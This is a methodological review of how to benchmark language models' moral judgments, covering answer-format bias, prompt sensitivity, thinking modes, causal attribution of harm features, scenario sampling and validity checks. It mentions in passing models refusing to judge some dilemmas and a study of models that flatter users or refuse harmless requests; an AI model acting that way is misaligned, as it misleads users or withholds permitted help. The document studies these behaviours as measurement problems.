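With reasoning off, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an apparent bias of −0.91 in the ordinary yes-or-no form, meaning it answered "no" about 95 percent of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. Almost all of the bias came from the surface of the question (the word and its position).

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had an apparent bias of only −0.08, so an author who checked it with flip pairs alone would probably have found nothing wrong. With neutral labels, however, its verdict attachment was +0.42. On the same scale as *b*, that means affirming about 71 percent of the questions, even though half of them ask the reverse of the other half. Its ordinary yes-or-no answers did not show this, presumably because opposing tendencies offset it. The attachment appeared with all five sets of labels and at all three reasoning levels, ranging from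 +0.16 to +0.42.

Many of Sonnet 4.5's answers did not match the required format, so its yes-or-no estimate uses only 43 percent of the planned sets of matching answers, and its result with A and B covers only 11 dilemmas. Huang also tested Luna by replacing the whole question instead of one verb, as Cheung and colleagues had done. Verdict attachment then fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, with intervals that included zero. Luna's large figure therefore describes how it handles "approve" and "oppose" and may not apply to other pairs of questions.

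Because "approve" and "oppose" aren't perfect opposites, someone who is neutral about an action can honestly say "no" to both, which would look like a bias towards "no". Huang has good evidence that this doesn't explain Sonnet 4.5's pull towards "no". The pull largely disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", and GPT-5.4-mini, which was also close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, showed almost none.

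When models could answer in their own words, judges from two model families both found a clear decision in 97.5 percent of 23,035 answers, and they never disagreed about which side such an answer took. Huang also had the models rate how acceptable the actions were. Within a configuration, the free-text decisions and the ratings ranked the dilemmas similarly, with a median correlation of 0.87. This convergent evidence from two methods with little in common suggests that the models have fairly stable judgments that the yes-or-no format distorts. However, the correlation shows only that the orderings are similar, so the two methods could still differ in how strongly they show a model endorsing each action.

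Huang's study is a single-author preprint. Its main analysis uses 18 dilemmas, leaving out two about a vet that several models refused to answer. The models may have seen the materials in training. An earlier version with fewer models concluded that verdict attachment was close to zero in every leading model. For benchmark authors, the main finding is that format pulls differ between models, so no standard correction will work for all of them.

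### How a format pull can hide an effect of severity

It may seem that a contrast benchmark avoids this problem, since both versions of a scenario use the same question and a constant bias should cancel. Huang's data suggest otherwise. The pull was strongest when a model was nearly undecided and weakest when it had a firm view. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

> *p*(±) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* ± *m*)/*s*))

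Here *θ* is the model's stance from its ratings, *m* is the strength of the format pull, and *s* is how gradually the answers change as the stance changes.

Suppose a model is asked whether the roofer acted wrongly, and its stance is −0.3 when the tile bruises a shoulder and +0.3 when it damages a spine. With *s* at 0.3 and no format pull, the model would answer "yes" 27 percent of the time for the bruise and 73 percent for the spinal injury, a gap of 46 points. A pull of 0.9 towards "no" would lower those figures to 2 and 12 percent, and the gap to 10 points.

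Asking the opposite question as well and averaging the results removes the bias but does not restore the gap. If the model is asked whether the roofer acted acceptably, "no" means "wrong", and the figures become 88 and 98 percent. The averages over both questions are 45 and 55 percent, still only 10 points apart. A strong pull from the answer format can therefore make a model seem almost insensitive to severity even in a perfectly balanced test. Ratings or free text are better for detecting the effect of severity, as long as the model's ratings stay away from the ends of the scale.

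The curve also explains why a small measured format bias can be misleading. If every scenario is clear-cut, even a model that is highly susceptible to format will give consistent answers. A benchmark author has to measure the bias using scenarios that leave the model undecided.

### Retelling 2,939 Reddit dilemmas

The answer format is only one part of a prompt. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) also changed how the story was told. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce 11 edited versions of each. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, and could decline to give a verdict.

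Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the protocol (the instructions for answering) for a smaller sample. The table shows how often verdicts differed from those in the standard form.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Surface: removing a sentence, or changing or adding a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Persuasion: adding a remark about the narrator or the other party | 10.8% |
| Viewpoint: a new first-person account without the forum's language | 21.3% |
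| Viewpoint: a third-person account | 27.3% |
| Protocol: instructions in the system prompt, a separate message that comes before the user's | 22.5% |
| Protocol: explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Protocol: the dilemma alone, with no instructions | 55.0% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva put the surface changes down largely to noise, because three identical runs failed to agree on 8.3 percent of posts on average. These figures aren't directly comparable. When two runs agree and the third does not, only one verdict in three is out of line, so 8.3 percent of posts corresponds to about 3 percent of individual verdicts, or slightly more for a fresh run. Surface edits therefore probably did change some verdicts.

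The viewpoint effect is clearly larger than noise, but viewpoint may not be the main cause. The new first-person version kept the narrator's perspective, yet it changed almost as many verdicts as the third-person version. Both versions removed the forum's familiar language, so the models may have been responding to the genre of the text.

The protocol figures come from only 100 unedited posts, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. In the full collection, 55.6 percent of verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were by far the most stable. The protocol sample therefore overrepresents unstable verdicts, which weakens the claim that protocol matters more than anything else. Still, moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed more than a fifth of the verdicts.

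Without instructions, the models often offered advice and blamed nobody, and 21 percent of their answers contained no verdict. A language model classified these answers, but even two human annotators agreed on only 66 percent of a test sample when they used the full set of categories. They agreed on 89 percent when they only decided whether the narrator was to blame. Part of the 55 percent may therefore come from the classification. Huang's free-text answers were much clearer, probably because the prompt included an instruction to decide on a single course of action. An open answer format can work well as long as the prompt still requires a judgment.

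To check the edits, two reviewers read 100 edited posts and answered five yes-or-no questions about each, including whether the central conflict was the same and whether anything unintended had changed. Both found the conflict intact in every post, and 94 percent of the posts passed every check. With a sample of 100, the true pass rate could plausibly be from 88 to 97 percent. Each kind of edit had only about nine posts, too few to show that any one kind is reliable. Reviewers who compare texts can also miss what an ordinary reader would infer from one version, which is what a test of information equivalence measures.

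### Which changes should leave a verdict alone

A changed verdict is a mistake only if the edit gave the model no good reason to change it. Some edits in these studies clearly gave no such reason, but others added facts that could justify a different verdict.

| Change | Could it justify a different verdict? |
|---|---|
| The order or labels of the answers | No |
| Where the instructions appear | No |
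| The weather or the time of day | No, unless it affects the act, as ice affects driving |
| A missing sentence | Yes, if the sentence contained an excuse |
| A third-person account | Possibly, because people tend to describe their own quarrels favorably |
| "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | Possibly, if those people know something the post leaves out |
| "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | Yes, because it is a new fact about the narrator's conduct |

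van Nuenen and Sachdeva draw a similar line. They expect verdicts to stay the same after surface and viewpoint edits, but accept that a persuasive remark may be evidence. Their expectation about viewpoint is open to question. A careful reader can reasonably trust a neutral account more than one written by a party to the dispute, so some of the changes may reflect good judgment.

One case is hard to classify. A man tries to talk his girlfriend out of a cup of tea because caffeine makes her anxious, then asks whether he was wrong. Most of the models blamed no one. When the post ended instead with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him. The models made a mistake if the question is about what he did while making the tea, since his later opinion of himself is irrelevant to that, but if it is about what kind of partner he is, his certainty may count against him.

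The author has to use the construct statement to settle such cases before running the test. For the roofer, the statement covers only the injury, so a sentence about his remorse should be the same in every version. An edit that keeps most of the words is not always harmless. Schröder and colleagues deliberately used small rewordings to reverse what an act meant.

### Instant and thinking modes

Many models offer a thinking mode, in which they generate reasoning before they answer. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments* (Madur, 2026) compared thinking and instant modes in five models on 100 scenarios. Each model answered every scenario three times in each mode. Agreement between models was 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each changed their majority verdict between modes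 on 1 percent of scenarios, GPT-5.5 on 6 percent, DeepSeek-V3.1 on 8 percent and Qwen3.5 on 9 percent.

On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed in instant mode, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 out of 10 to 6.7 with thinking. Madur treats this result cautiously because it is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Another weakness is that Madur selected these scenarios because the models had disagreed on them, so some of that disagreement was probably due to chance and would have shrunk in any second run, even without thinking.

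The amount of reasoning in "thinking" mode also varied widely between models. Claude used an average of 33 tokens for its reasoning, while Qwen used 2,639. Claude's verdicts may have been stable because it barely used the mode. Huang found the same problem with Sonnet 4.6, which did no reasoning on 96.5 percent of calls at a low reasoning setting.

When Huang's models did reason at length, the answer format usually influenced them less. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias moved 0.70 points closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, however, maximum reasoning left the word effect in place, though it nearly eliminated the position effect. Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22, while its apparent bias hardly moved. Reasoning models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's protocol sample still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts. Thinking mode therefore doesn't replace testing several forms, and an author who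 uses it should report how many reasoning tokens the model actually produced.

### The smallest set of forms

In Huang's ratings, only about 10 percent of the variance between forms for a typical configuration came from random differences between repeated runs, so asking the same question 100 times cannot replace asking it in different ways. Most of the remaining variance came from the wording of the question and the direction of the scale, so these are worth varying. The length of the scale accounted for only 2 to 3 percent and can stay fixed.

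A severity benchmark that uses ratings could manage with six requests for each version of a scenario.

| Form | Requests |
|---|---|
| "How wrong was it to work without the barrier?", with 7 as the worst rating and then with 1 as the worst | 2 |
| "How acceptable was it to work without the barrier?", with the scale in both directions | 2 |
| An exact repeat of one of these, to measure noise | 1 |
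| An open question that asks for a definite judgment | 1 |

Forty pairs of scenarios require 480 requests per model. Two judges from different model families can classify each open answer by whether it calls the conduct "wrong" or "not wrong", since finer categories would probably be unreliable. The open answers will miss small effects of severity, but they can show when a model rates the roofer's conduct as very wrong and then defends it in its own words.

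A benchmark that needs yes-or-no verdicts should add the eight forms with neutral labels and a pair in which the whole question changes. This raises the total to 16 requests per version, or 1,280 for the 40 pairs.

The author should calculate the effect of severity separately for each form before averaging. Suppose severity raises the wrongness rating by 1.9, 1.7, 1.8 and 0.2 points in the four forms. The average is 1.4, above the 0.5 that the construct statement requires, but in one form severity has almost no effect. An average alone, like the one Sauter and Schirmer took over six forms, would not show this. The construct statement also requires the rise to appear under different wordings, so the author cannot claim that the model is sensitive to severity in general until further tests explain the fourth result.

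## Estimating which harm feature moved the verdict

Verdicts that are consistent across every question format can still change for the wrong reason. Lin points out that when researchers study a model itself, the same answer is often both a measurement and the outcome of an experiment. The earlier checks concern the measurement, but the experiment also requires working out what caused the answer to change.

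Suppose a model rates the shove at the office party on a scale from 1 (not at all permissible) to 7 (completely permissible), and its rating is 1.1 points lower when the colleague's elbow breaks than when it bruises. The effect of the edit on the verdict is −1.1, but the construct statement is about the effect of perceived severity, which may differ.

Estimating the effect of the edit requires only a fair comparison. With people, the author randomly assigns each reader one version, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. With a model, the author can submit the two versions in separate requests, so the model doesn't see the first when it judges the second. But the author can't randomly assign perceived severity, because readers form that perception from the wording, often along with other perceptions. Estimating its effect therefore requires further assumptions.

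### The average marginal component effect

A scenario usually has several features that vary, and the effect of one can depend on the others. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, define a single number that summarises the effect of one feature. Conjoint analysis is a survey method in which people judge invented profiles, such as political candidates, whose features the researcher varies at random. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the change in the average answer when one feature changes, averaged over all the combinations of the other features:

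> AMCE = sum over all combinations *t* of [average verdict(grave injury, *t*) − average verdict(slight injury, *t*)] × share of *t*

In these invented permissibility ratings for the roofer, the only other feature is whether he followed the safety rules.

| | Bruised shoulder | Spinal injury | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules | 6.4 | 6.0 | −0.4 |
| Ignored the rules | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |

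If the roofer follows the rules in half the scenarios, the AMCE of severity is −1.0. If he ignores them in 90 percent, it is −1.48, even though the model's answer to each version has not changed. An author who reports an AMCE therefore has to report the mix of scenarios too. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest weighting all combinations equally unless there is a strong reason not to, and warn that researchers could choose weights that exaggerate an effect. They also define an interaction effect, which here is the effect of severity when the roofer ignores the rules minus its effect when he follows them, or −1.2. Without it, readers would not learn that this model gives severity little weight when the roofer follows the rules.

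Some combinations of features make no sense. In an experiment on immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues never described a doctor or research scientist as having less than two years of college. They average a feature's effect only over combinations that can occur with both of the levels being compared. A falling paintbrush could not break anyone's spine, so if a benchmark also varied what falls from the roof, scenarios with a paintbrush would have to be left out when averaging the effect of a spinal injury.

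When the features vary independently, the estimated effect of injury severity is the average verdict in scenarios with a grave injury minus the average in those with a slight one. The author doesn't need to test every combination of features. In an experiment that described presidential candidates by eight features, 311 people rated 3,466 profiles, less than 2 percent of the 186,624 possible.

Sauter and Schirmer describe the average shift in their dilemmas as an AMCE. They average over a different set of scenarios for each variation, with 269 for the consequentialist variation, 138 for the emotional one and 178 for the relational one. Part of the difference between the variations could therefore come from the scenarios. Comparing the variations on only the 108 scenarios that have all three would be fairer.

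### Separating words and separating perceptions

An average marginal component effect (AMCE) describes the effect of whatever the researcher changed, even if several things changed at once. Hainmueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which Brader, Valentino and Suhay varied an immigrant's ethnicity in a news story by changing his face, name and country of origin together. The effects are aliased, meaning the results cannot show which of the three changes mattered, or whether readers also inferred something about his education or religion.

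Edit B of the office party scenario has the same problem. It made the bruise deep and painful and also sent the colleague "crashing" over the chair. The author could vary the two phrases independently, which takes four versions. If the painful bruise lowered permissibility by 0.1 points and the crash lowered it by 0.9, the crash would account for most of the drop.

This separates the effects of the words but not the effects of the perceptions they create. "Crashing" could have lowered the rating because the shove seemed malicious or because the fall seemed more dangerous. Even a minimal edit can change several beliefs, as changing the price did in Gui and Toubia's experiment.

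### Two edits and two equations

If two edits change the same two perceptions in different proportions, simple algebra can divide the effect on the verdict between those perceptions. The table repeats the rises that human raters reported for the office party scenario and adds invented verdicts. Suppose the model's own ratings of severity and intent, collected separately from its verdicts, rise by the same amounts as the human ratings. Since edit B raised mostly intent, the author now uses it as an edit of intent.

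| | Change in perceived severity | Change in perceived intent | Change in permissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | +2.0 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Edit B | +0.4 | +1.6 | −1.0 |

An author who went by the labels would credit the whole effect of edit A to severity and the whole effect of edit B to intent:

> Severity: −1.1 / 2.0 = −0.55 per point
>
> Intent: −1.0 / 1.6 = −0.63 per point

Both figures are too large, because each edit also changed the other perception. Let *s* be the effect of one point of perceived severity and *i* the effect of one point of perceived intent. Then:

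> Edit A: 2.0*s* + 0.5*i* = −1.1
>
> Edit B: 0.4*s* + 1.6*i* = −1.0

Multiplying the second equation by 5 gives 2.0*s* + 8.0*i* = −5.0. Subtracting the first leaves 7.5*i* = −3.9, so *i* = −0.52 and *s* = −0.42. Edit A lowered the rating by 1.1 points, 0.84 through severity and 0.26 through intent. The labels overstated the effect of severity by almost a third.

The answer also depends on how precisely the author knows the side effects. In the human check with 40 raters per version, the interval for edit A's effect on intent ran from −0.03 to 1.03. Moving the true figure from the lower end to the upper end would change *s* from −0.56 to −0.26.

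### The assumptions behind the weights

The equations assume linearity, meaning that a point of severity has the same effect anywhere on the scale, and whether or not the man seems malicious. The first condition is doubtful when a rating scale puts very different injuries in its top two points. The roofer ratings above violate the second, since severity mattered four times as much when the man had ignored the rules.

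They also assume that the edits influence the verdict only through the two perceptions the author measured. Suppose edit B also makes the shove seem more humiliating, which takes 0.3 points off the rating. Severity and intent then account for only −0.7 of the edit's effect, and the correct solution is *s* = −0.47 and *i* = −0.32. Leaving out one perception changed both weights, especially the weight on intent. The author could not have detected this error from the original equations, because they still had an exact solution.

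A third edit can help test the assumptions. If edit C raises severity and intent by one point each, the weights predict a change of −0.42 − 0.52 = −0.94. A measured change of −1.7, with a small margin of error, would show that at least one assumption is false. A change close to −0.94 would support the assumptions but not prove them, because an unmeasured perception could affect the results of all three edits in a way that still fits. With more edits than perceptions, the author can find the weights that best fit all the edits together. Economists call this approach instrumental variables, with the edits as the instruments.

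### Edits that change both features in the same ratio

The algebra works only because edits A and B have different profiles. Suppose the author replaces edit B with a milder version of edit A, which raises severity by 1.2 and intent by 0.3 and changes the verdict by −0.66. Both edits now raise severity four times as much as intent, so the second equation is just the first multiplied by 0.6. All of these weights fit both edits perfectly:

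| Severity | Intent | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.55 | 0 | Only severity matters |
| −0.42 | −0.52 | Both matter |
| 0 | −2.20 | Only intent matters |

To tell whether intent or injury moved the verdict, the author needs an edit that changes the two in a different ratio, such as one that makes the harm more intentional but leaves the injury the same. More answers from the model would not help, nor would 100 more edits with the same ratio.

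Edits with almost the same ratio are more dangerous because the equations still have a solution. Suppose the second edit raises severity by 1.2 and intent by 0.4, and the true weights are −0.42 and −0.52. An error of 0.1 points in the measured verdict for that edit would move the estimate for intent from −0.52 to −1.52. With edits A and B, the same error in the verdict for edit B would move it by only 0.07. This is another reason to check in the pilot how each edit changes every feature, since the author can calculate from those ratings alone whether the weights can be separated.

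### Why perceived harm is a poor predictor to put in a regression

Perceived harm can follow the verdict, as when people who condemn an act see more harm in it. Fitting a regression, a formula that predicts the verdicts from severity ratings across all the scenarios, may seem simpler, but it cannot show whether the ratings influenced the verdicts or the verdicts influenced the ratings. The two equations also partly have this problem. If edit B's 0.4 points of severity were only a result of the model's condemnation, the right weights would be −0.39 and −0.63.

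Rating error also distorts the results. Suppose perceived severity lowers permissibility by 0.50 for every point, but 40 percent of the variation in the severity ratings is random error. The regression would show an effect of only about −0.30, because part of each difference in ratings is not a difference in perception. With two features, the error also causes part of one feature's effect to be attributed to the other. Suppose true severity and true intent have the same spread and correlate at 0.5, intent has no effect, and the model's intent ratings contain no error. The regression would give −0.26 for severity and −0.12 for intent. Intent appears to matter because it predicts the part of severity that the ratings did not capture. The equations suffer less from random error because they use averages over many ratings.

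An author might also add perceived intent to the regression to hold it constant. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) explains what is wrong with this, using an imaginary trial of a civics course meant to raise turnout. A researcher wants to know what the course does apart from making students more interested in politics, so he compares only students who have little interest afterwards. The uninterested students who took the course are those it failed to interest, and many of them are poor. The uninterested students who didn't take it include some whom it would have interested. The first group may vote less than the second even if the course raised turnout, because selecting students by their interest after the course undoes the randomization.

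A reader who sees no malice in a shove even after learning that it broke an elbow is probably unusually charitable, and would find almost any shove more permissible than other readers would. Comparing such readers with everyone who sees no malice in a shove that caused a bruise would make the fracture seem to matter less than it does. Montgomery and colleagues show that this bias can have any direction and any size.

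The mistake is common among careful researchers. Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 46.7 percent of them, the researchers controlled for a variable measured after the treatment or dropped cases based on one. In 12 percent of the 75, the article itself showed that the treatment had affected that variable.

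Researchers can safely control for features that the author assigned and for measurements taken before the reader sees the scenario, such as a model's average verdict on unrelated stories.

### Dropping runs and scenarios that fail a check

Montgomery and colleagues warn against dropping participants who fail a manipulation check. Benchmark authors may be tempted to filter a model's answers in the same way. For example, an author might ask a model about the injury and the shove in the same conversation, many times for each version, and keep only the runs in which the model calls the bruise minor or the fracture serious.

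The model gives severity no weight. Half its runs are stern and rate the shove 3, and the other half are lenient and rate it 5, whatever the injury. The stern runs also tend to describe either injury as serious.

| | Stern runs that pass | Lenient runs that pass | All runs that pass | Average permissibility before dropping | Average permissibility after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruise | 40% | 90% | 65% | 4.00 | 4.38 |
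| Fracture | 90% | 40% | 65% | 4.00 | 3.62 |

The author would report that the fracture lowered permissibility by 0.77 points, when its true effect is zero. The bias follows a formula that simplifies the one in Montgomery and colleagues:

> Difference after dropping = true effect + effect of sternness × (stern share after the fracture − stern share after the bruise)
>
> = 0 + (−2) × (0.692 − 0.308) = −0.77

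The bias comes from which runs pass, and comparing pass rates would not reveal it because the rate is 65 percent in both versions.

Refusals and unreadable answers can cause the same bias. If a model refuses to judge the fracture in its most cautious runs but nearly always answers about the bruise, its remaining verdicts on the fracture will look too lenient. Authors should report refusals for each version and show how the result would change if all refusals were counted as harsh verdicts or all as mild ones.

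Dropping a whole scenario does less damage, because it removes both versions and the comparison within each remaining scenario stays fair. But the average then describes only the remaining scenarios, not the full benchmark. Suppose a model registers the edits in 30 of 40 scenarios, with an average effect of −1.0, and misses them in the other 10, with an average effect of −0.1. Dropping those 10 changes the average effect from −0.78 to −1.0.

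The author should remove weak scenarios during the pilot with human raters, before the model gives any verdicts. Under the construct statement, the rise in wrongness should also persist when the model rates the agent as equally reckless in every version. The author should meet this condition by rewriting the scenarios and collecting new ratings, because controlling for recklessness afterwards would bring back the bias.

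### Why the scenario sets the sample size

An author can use a program to collect 40,000 verdicts in a few hours, but if they come from ten scenarios, they provide little evidence about other scenarios. Severity might matter a lot in the ten the author happened to write and very little in another ten. Clark warned psychologists about this problem in 1973, and *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) describes it as still largely ignored almost four decades later.

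The standard error of the average effect shows what extra answers can and cannot do:

> Standard error = √((*v*² + 2*e*²/*n*) / *k*)

Here *k* is the number of scenarios, *n* is the number of answers to each version, *v* is the standard deviation of the true effect between scenarios, and *e* is the standard deviation of repeated answers to the same version. Adding scenarios shrinks the whole expression, but adding answers per version shrinks only the part with *e*. The table uses *v* = 1.0 and *e* = 0.8.

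| Scenarios | Answers per version | Total answers | Correct standard error | Standard error if only the noise in repeated answers counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 400 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 2 | 400 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 20 | 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

With ten scenarios, collecting 100 times as many answers reduces the standard error by only 0.01, while spreading the original 400 answers over 100 scenarios reduces it by more than half. The last column shows how treating every answer as independent can mislead. Under that assumption, an average effect of −0.5 from ten scenarios and 40,000 answers would seem certain, but the correct 95 percent interval runs from about −1.2 to 0.2.

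The simplest correct analysis is to calculate one difference for each scenario and treat those differences as the data. Forty scenarios then give 40 numbers, however often the model answered. Resampling whole scenarios, as Huang did with dilemmas, follows the same principle. Hainmueller and colleagues similarly recommend grouping answers by respondent, because a person's answers resemble one another. A researcher testing a single model groups the answers by scenario instead.

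Unbalanced designs usually call for a mixed-effects model, the remedy that *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* proposes. For a severity benchmark with one language model, it could take this form:

> Verdict = (*b*₀ + *u*ⱼ) + (*b*₁ + *w*ⱼ) × severity + error

Severity is coded 0 for the slight injury and 1 for the grave one, and *b*₁ is its average effect. For each scenario *j*, *u*ⱼ allows for a generally harsher or milder verdict, and *w*ⱼ for a larger or smaller effect of severity. Leaving out *w*ⱼ assumes that severity matters equally in every scenario, and the standard errors will be almost as misleading as those in the last column. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, argue for including the maximal set of such terms when testing a hypothesis.

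Near-copies of a scenario add less information than the same number of distinct scenarios. Fifty versions of the roofer story with different names and street corners are closer to one scenario than to 50, because they all share any peculiarities of the falling-tile case. The author should group scenarios by template in the analysis or treat each template as one unit.

Rerunning the same scenarios, even on a newer model, cannot show that a result holds for other scenarios. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends drawing a new but comparable set of stimuli, and often a larger one. For the office party model, the author would write new stories with new edits, have the model rate severity and intent, and use the weights of −0.42 and −0.52 to predict the change in each verdict before collecting any verdicts.

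## Comparing the score with other tests and with behavior

Even when an author's estimates correctly predict a model's verdicts on new stories, all the evidence comes from one author and one kind of question, so the author also has to compare the score with the results of other tests and with the model's behavior. The order of these steps matters because a failure at one makes the later results hard to interpret.

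| Comparison | What counts as a failure | What the failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The same test again, with small changes | Low agreement | The score is largely noise or answer format, so it can't correlate highly with anything |
| Another test of sensitivity to severity | Low agreement | At least one test measures something else, or the construct is really two constructs |
| Tests of different constructs, such as general ability | High agreement | The other construct could explain the score |
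| Behavior | Low agreement | The test is wrong, the measure of behavior is poor, or judging and acting are different constructs |

Researchers usually make these comparisons by correlating scores across models, which takes more models than most studies have. If the true correlation between two perfectly measured scores is 0.5, a researcher needs about 29 models for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. If the scores have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the expected correlation falls to 0.27 (0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.5)), and the number of models needed rises to about 100. Models from the same developer also resemble one another, so 100 models provide less evidence than 100 unrelated ones would.

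### Repeating a morality questionnaire

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three questionnaires designed for people, on sexism, racism and morality. The models ranged from the small Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The morality test was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 items about care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. For some items, respondents rate how morally relevant a consideration is, such as whether someone was cruel. For others, they rate how much they agree with a general statement.

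The table shows how many answers to this questionnaire stayed exactly the same after a change. The averages are calculated from the published figures for each model.

| Change | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Every item reworded | 63% | 41–85% |
| Answer options in reverse order | 58% | 40–72% |
| "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:" | 88% | 61–97% |

Rewording can change people's answers too, and most models were about as consistent as the 144 Americans who answered both versions. Reversing the options should make almost no difference, so 58 percent is a poor result. But exact agreement is a strict standard on a six-point scale, because moving from 4 to 5 counts as a disagreement just as much as moving from 0 to 5. A model's average score for a foundation may therefore be steadier than its individual answers.

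### Abstract values and concrete cases

A second test of the same construct should use a different method. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues compared the answers that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now obsolete, gave to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with the models' judgments of short scenarios about specific violations. Jung and colleagues summarize the result as reasonable validity but low reliability. Nunes and colleagues report nearly the reverse. They found that the models were reasonably consistent within each test but that the abstract values the models endorsed conflicted with their judgments of the scenarios.

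The conflict they call hypocrisy can also arise in a model that applies its values consistently, if the scenarios differ in severity. The questionnaire measures how much cruelty matters to the model in general, while a scenario measures how wrong it considers one cruel act. A model that cares more about cruelty than disloyalty can still rate a mean remark as less wrong than a grave betrayal.

The three questionnaires Jung and colleagues used seem to agree better. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a rank correlation of 0.47), as people do. Models that endorsed authority more strongly tended to show more of a protective, condescending kind of sexism (0.43), and those that endorsed fairness more strongly tended to show less hostile sexism (−0.37). But with only 17 models, the 95 percent interval for each correlation includes zero. All three tests also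 use rating scales, so some of the agreement may come from the shared method.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares two ways of measuring the same habits, such as flattering users or refusing harmless requests. The 25 models rated statements about their own habits and also chose among four options in scenarios about those habits. The two resulting rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Each habit had only five scenarios, so noise may partly explain this result.

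### Testing whether a model has a moral ranking

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) asks whether models' moral judgments are transitive, meaning that a model that judges cruelty worse than betrayal and betrayal worse than disrespect also judges cruelty worse than disrespect. Without transitivity, no ranking of values can describe the model's choices.

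The researchers paired one-sentence violations of seven moral principles, including physical care, loyalty and sanctity, in all 21 possible combinations. For each pair, a model chose the morally worse situation. The researchers repeated this with six groups of violations, from the most to the least severe, and with the two situations in either order. That gave 12 sets of choices for each of five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast. They switched reasoning off and read the probabilities that each model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first word, rather than collecting repeated answers.

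| Standard | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| A single ranking predicts each choice with a probability of at least 50 percent | 36 |
| A single ranking predicts each choice with a probability of at least 90 percent | 8 |
| The model could be drawing at random from several consistent rankings | 13 |

Thirty-six consistent rankings are far more than chance would produce. If a coin toss decided each pair, only 0.24 percent of sets would form a consistent ranking (7! / 2²¹). But the rankings were unstable. Swapping the two situations changed the ranking, or the way a set failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's groups, the swap moved physical care from the most serious violation to the second least serious.

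Answer format could produce both results. If the pairs always list the principles in the same order, a model that always picks the first situation will produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and swapping the situations will reverse it. A consistent ranking is necessary for weighing values, as Wasson and colleagues say, but it is not evidence that the model weighed anything.

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. They call this an artifact of averaging. In an invented example of how this can happen, a model's choices in one set always rate cruelty worse than betrayal, betrayal worse than disrespect, and disrespect worse than cruelty. In another set, it always makes the opposite choices. Neither set has a ranking, but the average is 50 percent for every pair, which satisfies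 the first and third standards.

"Artifact" may be too strong a word for the results. Averaging over both orders is the usual way to remove a position bias, and it can reveal a real but weak ranking as well as create a false one. A researcher could find out which happened by deriving a ranking from three of the severity groups and checking whether it predicts the choices in the other three. Even a real ranking might reflect differences in severity, because people had rated the physical-care violations as more severe than the loyalty violations in every group. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the models perceived the severity or the principles as people do.

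The same method can provide a second measure of sensitivity to severity. The four injuries in the roofer scenario form six pairs, and for each pair the model can choose the version in which the roofer acted more wrongly. Random choices would produce a consistent ranking 37.5 percent of the time, so consistency alone means little. They would produce the predicted order only 1.6 percent of the time. However, a side-by-side comparison makes it obvious that the roofer did the same thing each time. A model might rate the versions differently when they are presented separately but equally wrong when they are presented together. In that case, both methods could be working properly, and the disagreement between them would be evidence about how luck affects the model's judgments.

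### Scores that follow general ability

Scores on two moral tests can correlate because more capable models do better on both. For *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues, including Dan Hendrycks, who also worked on ETHICS, combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into one score. They did this for dozens of models and correlated the capability scores with results on each safety benchmark. Results on many of the benchmarks, including ETHICS, largely followed general capability. The title refers to the risk that developers will present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. The models are old, but anyone with a table of scores can repeat the analysis.

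A simplified version shows what to look for. Suppose two severity benchmarks correlate at 0.60 across models, and each correlates at 0.75 with general capability. The correlation that remains after controlling for capability is:

> (0.60 − 0.75 × 0.75) / (1 − 0.75²) = 0.09

The two benchmarks looked as if they measured the same moral construct, but nearly all their agreement came from capability.

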